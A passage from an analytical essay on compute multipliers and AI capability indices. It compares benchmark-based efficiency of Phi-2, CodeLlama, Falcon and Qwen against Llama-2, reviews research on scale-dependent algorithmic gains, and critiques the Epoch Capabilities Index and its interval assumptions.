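A simpler check doesn't need the fitted weights. If a model lies on the Llama-2 line, it should match the same hypothetical Llama-2 model on every benchmark, so its multiplier should not depend on the benchmark. Ruan and colleagues' data include Llama-2 7B, trained with $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and Llama-2 70B, trained with ten times that.

On MMLU, for example, Llama-2 7B scores 43.8%, Phi-2 57.9% and Llama-2 70B 69.8%, which puts Phi-2 54% of the way from the small model to the large one. If scores rise linearly with log compute, a Llama-2 model would need $8.4 \times 10^{22} \times 10^{0.54}$, or about $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, to match Phi-2, which is 13 times the compute Phi-2 used. When a model scores below Llama-2 7B or above Llama-2 70B, the comparison gives only an upper or lower limit.

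The table shows multipliers calculated in this way for four models:

| Benchmark | Phi-2 | Llama-65B | Falcon-40B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| ARC-C | 13 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | below 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Winogrande | below 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | below 0.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 28 | 0.9 | 1.0 | above 5 |
| XWinograd | below 3.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | below 0.5 |
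| HumanEval | above 37 | 0.6 | – | above 5 |

The exact figures assume that scores rise in a straight line with log compute, which is only roughly true. The chat versions of Llama-2 make 43% of their total MMLU gain between the 7B and 13B models, a step that covers only 27% of the distance in log compute. If the base models' scores curve the same way, Phi-2's multiplier on MMLU is closer to 10 than to 13. The upper and lower limits hold for any curve in which Llama-2's scores rise with compute.

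#### Phi-2 and CodeLlama

No single compute multiplier fits Phi-2's scores on both HellaSwag and HumanEval. On HellaSwag it scores 74.9%, below Llama-2 7B's 77.7%, so its multiplier is under 3.7. On HumanEval it scores 49.4%, above Llama-2 70B's 29.9%, so its multiplier is above 37. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, but a gap of 32 problems is too large to be due to chance.

On XWinograd, Phi-2's compute multiplier relative to Llama-2 is probably below 1. Extending the Llama-2 line down to Phi-2's compute predicts a score of about 72%, but Phi-2 scores 53%.

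An older model, Phi-1.5, used $1.17 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and has almost the same MMLU score as Llama-2 7B, which used 72 times as much. If the two Phi models count as one family, the family's MMLU multiplier fell from 72 to about 13 while its compute rose 19-fold. For each tenfold increase in compute, Phi gained 90% as many points as Llama-2 on HellaSwag, 42% as many on MMLU and 10% as many on Winogrande. Phi's scores therefore seem to follow a line with a different direction from Llama-2's. But two models are very limited evidence, and the Phi and Llama-2 models cover different ranges of compute.

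CodeLlama makes a cleaner comparison because Meta produced it by training Llama-2 further on program code. The extra training increased the 7B model's total compute by 26%, which would have added about 2.6 points on MMLU if CodeLlama had followed Llama-2's trend of score against compute. Instead, its MMLU score fell from 43.8% to 31.1%, and its HellaSwag score fell from 77.7% to 60.8%. HumanEval was the only one of the seven benchmarks to improve, rising from 12.8% to 33.5%, slightly above Llama-2 70B's score. CodeLlama-7B's compute multiplier is therefore below 0.8 on MMLU and close to 8 or more on HumanEval.

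The larger CodeLlama models show a similar trade-off. Between the 7B and 70B versions, CodeLlama gains 26.5 points on MMLU per tenfold increase in compute, and Llama-2 gains 26.0. The rates are also similar on ARC-C (15.6 and 14.3), Winogrande (10.4 and 9.7) and HumanEval (19.8 and 17.1). The two families' lines are therefore roughly parallel on these tests, with CodeLlama well ahead on HumanEval and behind on the other three. On HellaSwag, however, CodeLlama gains 16.1 points per tenfold increase and Llama-2 gains 9.6. The CodeLlama models between those two sizes are also scattered around the family's line.

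#### General-purpose families

Supporters of effective compute can reasonably reply that Phi and CodeLlama were unlikely to have an ordinary mix of abilities, because Microsoft trained Phi on synthetic text and Meta trained CodeLlama for programming. Forecasters mostly care about general-purpose models from large developers, which may lie much closer to one line.

Llama-65B, the largest model in Meta's first Llama generation, supports the reply. Six of its seven multipliers are between 0.6 and 1.2, so a Llama-2 model would need roughly the same compute to match it on most tests. The seventh, on XWinograd, is 0.3. Llama-2 gains only 7 points on XWinograd for a tenfold increase in compute, so a one-point error in a model's score changes its multiplier by about 40%, compared with 9% on MMLU. Scoring about 3 points higher on XWinograd would raise Llama-65B's multiplier there to 0.9.

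Falcon, made by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is a more independent test than two generations from the same company. Falcon-40B's multipliers run from 0.9 to 2.1, a narrow range given how sensitive some of them are to small errors. However, the data include no HumanEval score for Falcon, and programming is where the specialised families stood out most.

Falcon's multipliers are less consistent across sizes. Falcon-180B used nearly 16 times as much compute as Falcon-40B but scores slightly below Llama-2 70B on MMLU, so its multiplier there is 0.22, compared with 1.1 for Falcon-40B. It beats Llama-2 70B on the other five tests, so calculating its multipliers on those means extending the Llama-2 line a little past the 70B model. This gives values between 0.2 and 0.5, though they would be higher if Llama-2's scores levelled off. All six multipliers are lower than Falcon-40B's,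 by factors of 2 to 7. The two large Falcon models therefore seem to lie on roughly the same line as Llama-2 but move along it more slowly as compute increases.

The smallest multi-purpose Falcon model fits less well. Falcon-7B slightly outscores Llama-2 7B on HellaSwag but gets only 28% on MMLU, close to guessing.

Even in the first Llama generation, the MMLU multiplier falls with scale, from 1.5 for the 13B model to 1.1 for the 30B and 0.9 for the 65B. The decline is small enough that a constant of about 1 would serve most purposes.

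Alibaba's Qwen1.5 is also a general-purpose family, but Qwen1.5-7B is far from the Llama-2 line. It trails Llama-2 7B on Winogrande and beats Llama-2 70B on TruthfulQA and HumanEval. Its HumanEval lead could be luck, since it solved 57 of the 164 problems to Llama-2 70B's 49. Luck matters less on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have thousands of questions, and its multipliers there are 2.5 and 0.6, a fourfold difference. Some of the MMLU advantage may come from training on questions with lettered answers, so the two families might be closer after Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' shared tuning.

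A large spread can occur within one company's general-purpose models too. Llama-3 8B used $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, almost as much as Llama-2 70B, mostly because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its multiplier is 0.24 on Winogrande and 0.87 on MMLU. A different split of compute between parameters and tokens could produce this pattern, since in the latent-variable estimates common sense seems to depend more on parameters and mathematics more on tokens.

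How much spread is tolerable depends on how much the models being compared differ in compute. A multiplier that is off by a factor of 2 hardly affects the expected ranking of two models that differ a thousandfold in compute, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two models with similar compute. Qwen1.5-7B's multipliers span more than a factor of 10, as much as the difference in compute between Llama-2 7B and 70B.

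### Efficiency gains that grow with compute

Controlled training runs can show more precisely than leaderboards whether a multiplier changes with scale, because families on leaderboards have few models and their recipes vary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, compares older and newer training methods by how much compute each needs to reach the same loss.

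Researchers conventionally assumed that the multiplier stays constant. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted several formulas to historical results, including some in which better methods change how steeply loss falls with scale. These changes were very small, so the main estimates omit them. According to Gundlach and colleagues, that study estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

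Gundlach and colleagues first looked for this gain in a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component of the 3.6-million-parameter model at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. A newer activation function reduced that compute by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a newer placement of normalisation by 1.87. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%.

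Multiplying the separate estimates for four components predicted a combined gain of 3.55x, but replacing all four together gave only 1.33x. We therefore can't combine two families' multipliers by listing their improvements and multiplying the published gains.

#### LSTMs and Transformers

A much larger gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text, with at most 29 million parameters. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of what would remain however good the model became, and fitted the rest as a power of compute:

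$$L - 1.9 = a\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer's loss therefore falls faster as compute grows. If an LSTM with compute $C$ and a Transformer with compute $C'$ have the same loss, the multiplier $C/C'$ is proportional to

$$C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{LSTM}}/\alpha_{\text{Transformer}}} = C^{\,1-0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}.$$

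Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the multiplier. In the experiments, it was 7.9 at a remaining loss of 3.4 and 29 at a remaining loss of 2.5. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels, when the Transformer appeared, gives a multiplier of about 77.

This has the same form as two families on one line with different rates, where the log of the multiplier is linear in log compute. But the experiment measured only loss on one dataset, so it can't show whether the two architectures share a line across many skills. Architecture had little effect in the experiments of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which is some reason to expect that they would, although those experiments didn't include LSTMs.

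Modern and older Transformers scale almost identically. Reverting four components of a modern Transformer to older versions lowered the scaling exponent from 0.093 to 0.089. With these exponents, the modern version's compute multiplier rises by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute. If two families both use Transformers, train on the same data and divide compute between parameters and tokens in the same way, a constant multiplier could describe their relative efficiency well over several orders of magnitude of compute.

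#### How developers divide the compute

Changing how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens can also produce a multiplier that grows. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla loss formula was correct and calculated how much compute the older rule wastes.

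Switching to the Chinchilla rule improves compute efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which the researchers take as typical of notable models in 2023. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, their formula gives a factor of about 18. These figures are calculated, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know which rule many past developers followed.

#### The total gain and how uncertain it is

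The compute multiplier for the same set of improvements depends heavily on the size of the training run. At 2023 levels of compute, moving from LSTMs to Transformers multiplies efficiency by an estimated 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, which makes the 2023 methods about 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. At around $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

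The large figure is quite uncertain, because the biggest Transformer runs used only about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP and the extrapolation covers nearly five more orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP held fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, which researchers have had years to do for Transformers.

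The findings conflict less with *Algorithmic progress in language models* than they may seem to. That study's formulas let the exponents change at a steady rate, which could miss a single large change when the field adopted Transformers. Later models also tend to use more compute, so in historical data a gain that grows with compute can look like steady progress from new discoveries.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the matter as settled. It describes the Gundlach results as conclusive evidence against the usual formula, capability $= A \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of algorithms and $T$ is training compute. As an extreme alternative it offers

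$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

Under this formula, raising $A$ above $T$ has no effect until compute increases too. Suppose both are 100, in arbitrary units. Making the algorithms ten times better leaves capability at 10,000, and then making compute ten times larger raises it to 1,000,000. Without the better algorithms, the extra compute would have raised it to only 100,000. "Conclusive" seems too strong for results that rely on such a long extrapolation, but the formula is a useful illustration. It drops the constant multiplier but still treats capability as a single number.

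The paper also raises the possibility that developers found methods suited to large scale because they were increasing compute at the time. If so, a field with a fixed compute budget might have found other methods that work better in small runs.

#### The choice of reference

When multipliers change with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference architecture. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. The models' multiplier relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their multiplier relative to ordinary Transformers stays at 2, the researchers' estimate for the gain from mixture-of-experts, so measured progress is zero.

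The constant factor of 2 may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute, but the estimated gain is sevenfold at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one and 20-fold at only $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other.

Other gains may shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper which claims that filtering out low-quality text helps small training runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A family that owes its efficiency to filtering could then have a large multiplier for its small models and no gain for its largest. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to increase with scale, but notes that nobody has measured how the multiplier changes with compute.

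This matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. One such proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which would steadily weaken any fixed cap. But if much of the past improvement came from methods that work best in very large runs, progress below the cap would be slower. Forethought concludes that a cap would be more effective than earlier estimates suggested, and that there would be less need to also restrict research on algorithms.

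## Single-number capability indices and the newest models

The comparisons with Llama-2 work because all the models have scores on the same benchmarks. Newer models rarely have scores on those benchmarks, since most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by estimating one number per model from whatever benchmark scores are available. It therefore covers the newest models, but its method assumes part of the one-axis claim.

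### How the index joins incomplete scores

The index comes from the statistical model of Ho and colleagues. The score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$ is

$$B_{jm} = \sigma\big(\alpha_j\,(Q_m - d_j)\big),$$

where $Q_m$ is the model's capability, $d_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_j$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

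Models that took both an old and a new test link the two. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A second model scores 88% on the old test, which puts it 2 units higher, and 27% on the new one, so the new test's difficulty is 1 unit above that model's capability. A third model scores 73% on the new test, so its capability is 1 unit above that test's difficulty. The third model is therefore 4 units above the first, though they never took the same test.

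Nobody knows the slopes beforehand, so a least-squares fit estimates them together with the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, after dropping models with three or fewer scores. They fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, Winogrande, at 0 and its slope at 1, because the scale has no natural zero or unit.

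Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a later version that uses Bayesian modelling to estimate each value and its uncertainty. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on the published index. These two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points.

### How well one number fits

In cross-validation, the formula explains 86% of the variance in scores it wasn't fitted to, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it did equally well.

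An error of 10 points can correspond to a large difference in compute. Near the middle of Winogrande's curve, 10 points correspond to 0.4 units of capability. By the paper's average estimate of how capability rises with compute, gaining 0.4 units takes about 11 times the compute. On a benchmark whose curve is three times as steep, 10 points correspond to 2.2 times the compute.

The formula can only represent a family's efficiency as one number, so the good overall fit doesn't show that one number is enough. The log-odds of every expected score is $\alpha_j(Q_m - d_j)$, which depends on the model only through its capability $Q_m$, so all families lie on the same line by construction. If a family is efficient in mathematics and inefficient in language, the fit gives its models an intermediate capability and treats the remaining differences in their scores as error.

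Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists index values for 149 models, with Phi-2 at 106.0, Llama-2 13B at 103.4 and Llama-2 70B at 113.6. Measured against a line through the four Llama-2 models in the list, Phi-2's compute multiplier is about 16. That single figure replaces separate benchmark multipliers that ranged from below 3.7 on HellaSwag to above 37 on HumanEval.

Most of the variance in the scores is between weak and strong models, so the formula can explain 86% of it even if model families have quite different profiles. The formula's errors are better evidence of whether they do. If the errors were random, a developer's models would do better than predicted on a type of task in one generation and worse in the next.

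Some prediction errors persist across model generations. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and to fall short on GeoBench, where a model works out a location from images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, the software advantage had lasted through most generations of Claude. The deficit in mathematics may be closing, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general index.

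These later results come from separate indices for mathematics and software. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. All the indices are rescaled to the same level, so they can show which models are relatively good at mathematics but not whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

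The newest models differ in the same way. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the general index and 167 in software. Astra's mathematics score was a record, so Astra leads in mathematics and Fable 5.1 leads in software.

The compute equivalent of Astra's 6-point gap between mathematics and software depends on the model family used for the conversion. The Llama-2 models gain about 16 index points per tenfold increase in compute, and the Llama 3.1 models gain about 7. At those rates, the gap corresponds to a factor of between 2 and 7 in compute. The conversion is rough because both families are much weaker than Astra, but even a factor of 2 matters when comparing models with similar compute.

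Developers' preparation for well-known benchmarks doesn't seem to distort the index much. Ho and colleagues split recent benchmarks into those on which at least one of eight large developers had reported a result and those on which none had, then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, which is equivalent to less than three months of progress at the frontier, and a random split would often produce a gap that large. But this is weak evidence, because training on a general question format could raise scores in both groups.

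### From the index to a yearly gain in efficiency

Ho and colleagues also used the index to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. They assumed that

$$Q_m = k \ln C_m + a_m,$$

where $C_m$ is training compute, $k$ is the return on compute and $a_m$ is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. They estimated $k$ from three Llama families, each trained with one recipe, and averaged the results to get 0.168. With that $k$, each model's capability and compute determine its $a_m$.

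Among the best models at each date, $a$ rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of $\Delta a$ has the same effect as multiplying compute by $e^{\Delta a/k}$, so the central estimate is

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The compute needed to reach the same capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year, with an uncertainty range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Much of this uncertainty comes from $k$, which differs a lot between the Llama generations.

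The paper's alternative methods give quite different central estimates:

| Method | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6× | 1–50× |
| Models with the best algorithms for their date | 9× | 3–40× |
| One $k$ for all models, without separating families | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Models of similar capability compared directly | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |

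The third estimate is lower because a pooled fit credits compute with some of the benefit of better methods, which raises $k$ to 0.22.

Comparing models directly does not require $k$, but is unreliable for models released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, by the paper's estimate. As Ho and colleagues point out, extending that comparison to a full year would imply a gain of $5^{12}$ times, or more than 200 million times.

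The main estimate also assumes that better methods raise $a$ without changing $k$, and so save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong when the architecture changes. Ho and colleagues had too few frontier models at different scales to test it. They also excluded distilled models, but some may have remained because developers don't always disclose distillation.

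### Training compute at the frontier

Testing whether the index follows compute requires compute figures, and almost none are available for the newest models. Developers have not published the training compute of their closed 2026 models. For several flagship models from 2025, Epoch AI says only that they very likely used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

The public numbers for 2026 are guesses. An informal calculation on the forum page *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could be among the first models large enough to make good use of $10^{27}$ FLOP. That would take about 1.2 trillion active parameters (those used for each token) at 120 training tokens per parameter. But the amount of compute such a model could use is little evidence of how much Anthropic used.

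Some of the older compute figures are circular because they were estimated from benchmark scores, as was Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3 Opus. Including such models in a test would make the index appear to follow compute, because their compute was estimated by assuming that scores follow it.

The models below have estimates from other evidence, such as reported costs, hardware or token counts, though some are rough:

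| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.3 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |

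Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 19 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 scores slightly lower than GPT-5 with nearly eight times the compute, although the top of Grok 4's uncertainty range is very close to GPT-5's score. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked improvements in method that other developers had made.

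Growth in compute also explains little of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By these estimates, compute roughly tripled, which accounts for 0.19 of the 1.05 units between the two models with Ho and colleagues' average $k$. Even if GPT-5 used $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range, compute would account for about a third of the gap.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 is more striking because GPT-5 has the higher index even though, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it very likely used less compute in its final training run. GPT-5's index is 150, while GPT-4.5's is 137.2, with an upper limit of 139.3. If the index rose with compute at the rates of the two Llama families, closing this 12.8-point gap by scale alone would take between 6 and 57 times GPT-4.5's compute.

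These reversals rule out raw training compute as a common scale for frontier models. They are still compatible with the one-axis claim, which allows for differences in efficiency. But if OpenAI's efficiency changes this much within six months, its past models are of little use for estimating the efficiency term for the next one.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's advantage mainly to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Before September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The new methods made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that they let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, though the estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

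In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training would perform about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind of post-training. Tripling the second model's post-training would add $4 million, or 18% of its total cost, and would help at least as much as tripling its pretraining, which would add $40 million.

This advantage shrinks as post-training grows. When pretraining and post-training each use half of the compute, tripling post-training doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. A compute multiplier measured early in this growth would therefore be too high for later models. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs and predicted that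 GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Outsiders usually don't know how much compute post-training used. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Epoch AI assumes that it added between 1% and 100% to the compute of the earlier Kimi K2. The index score rose by 4.7 points between the two models. If compute doubled, the faster of the two Llama rates would account for the whole gain. If compute grew by 1%, almost all of the gain came from better methods.

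Computation at answer time further weakens the relationship between training compute and the index. A reasoning model can work through more or fewer steps before it answers, with no change in its training. When a model has results at several settings, Ho and colleagues use the best one, so the index measures the model and that setting together. Two models with equal training compute could have different index values because one developer allows its model to think for longer.

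The one-axis formula can include thinking time in the efficiency term only if longer thinking improves every skill the way more training would. That seems unlikely, because extra steps can help a model check a calculation but won't supply a fact it never learned.

### Four axes and human baselines

A 2026 extension of the index replaces the single capability with four and adds people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people do very well on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so a single scale with one order of difficulty can't fit both groups.

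In the extended version, every test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has a positive weight on each ability. The weighted sum, minus the benchmark's difficulty, goes through an S-curve that starts at the guessing rate. A strong ability can therefore make up for a weak one. The researchers named the resulting axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on them:

- Fluid intelligence covers ARC-AGI and a test of visual physics.
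- Scientific knowledge and reasoning covers chemistry, biology, GPQA and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems.
- Agentic capabilities covers long tasks such as software projects and remote freelance work.
- The fourth axis, called legacy QA, covers older question-answering tests that most models have nearly mastered.

The best models score above every human group on the scientific axis but below the human experts on fluid intelligence. Their scientific scores reflect the breadth of knowledge these tests reward, and don't mean that models do science better than scientists.

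Four axes predict held-out scores much better than one does. But the comparison includes the human scores and the puzzles that people find easy, so some of the improvement comes from differences between people and models. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many axes the models alone would need.

The data are also too sparse to determine four axes on their own, because only 6% of the possible scores exist. Repeated fits settled on the same axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten fits placed the human groups differently. In addition, no frontier model has taken the tests that most clearly define the legacy axis.

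The extension is good evidence that a single scale for people and models leaves out something important. It is weaker evidence about family efficiency, because it contains no compute figures and assumes that families improve over time. To test the one-axis claim, researchers would have to plot each family's four abilities against compute and check whether one multiplier fits all four.

### When only the order of models is reliable

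According to Epoch AI, the index is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026). He argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius, and that the index's intervals come from the choice of curve.

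For example, three models might score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. With the S-curve, the gaps between successive models are both 1 unit. With a straight line, the first gap is about one and a half times the second. Both fit Ho and colleagues' data equally well, so the data can't determine which spacing is right.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because the overall results hardly depend on the curve. Replacing each model's index with its rank also changes little, since the two correlate at about 0.97. His more serious objection is that the method requires every benchmark's curve to have the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores determine capability only up to a monotonic transformation, so they give the order of the models but not the distances between them.

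The intervals have changed between versions. On the index's current scale, the paper's results imply that the Llama-2 models gain about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 16 in Epoch AI's later list. The Llama 3.1 models gain about 7 in both. The later version therefore stretched the lower part of the scale by almost half and left the part above it nearly unchanged. This doesn't show which version is better, because the values for weak models are very uncertain, with a range of 68 to 103 for Llama-2 7B.

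This objection applies especially to claims that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI finds that the best index value rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Lewis suggests that new benchmarks may have caused some of the change. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. He calls this explanation far from conclusive, since the index method may have corrected for the sharper separation as intended.

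If only the order of models is reliable, claims about the size of a gain no longer hold. These include the acceleration in 2024 and Ho and colleagues' finding that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Forecasts that extend a straight line through the index are also unsupported, because the line would curve on a different scale. The estimate of a sixfold yearly gain is unsupported too, because it requires capability to rise linearly with log compute.

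GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 still holds, as does the conclusion that training compute alone doesn't determine the order of frontier models. Astra's lead in mathematics and Fable 5.1's lead in software should also hold if the gaps are larger than the measurement error. But an overall ranking still depends on the mix of tests, and adding more software benchmarks could put Fable 5.1 first.

Compute multipliers also remain valid without an interval scale, because they require only that two models be equally capable. On a plot of capability against log compute, a multiplier is the horizontal distance between two families' curves, and stretching or squeezing the vertical axis doesn't change that distance. Researchers could therefore test whether a multiplier is constant, and whether it is the same for every skill, if they had accurate compute figures and enough models in each family to find close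 matches.
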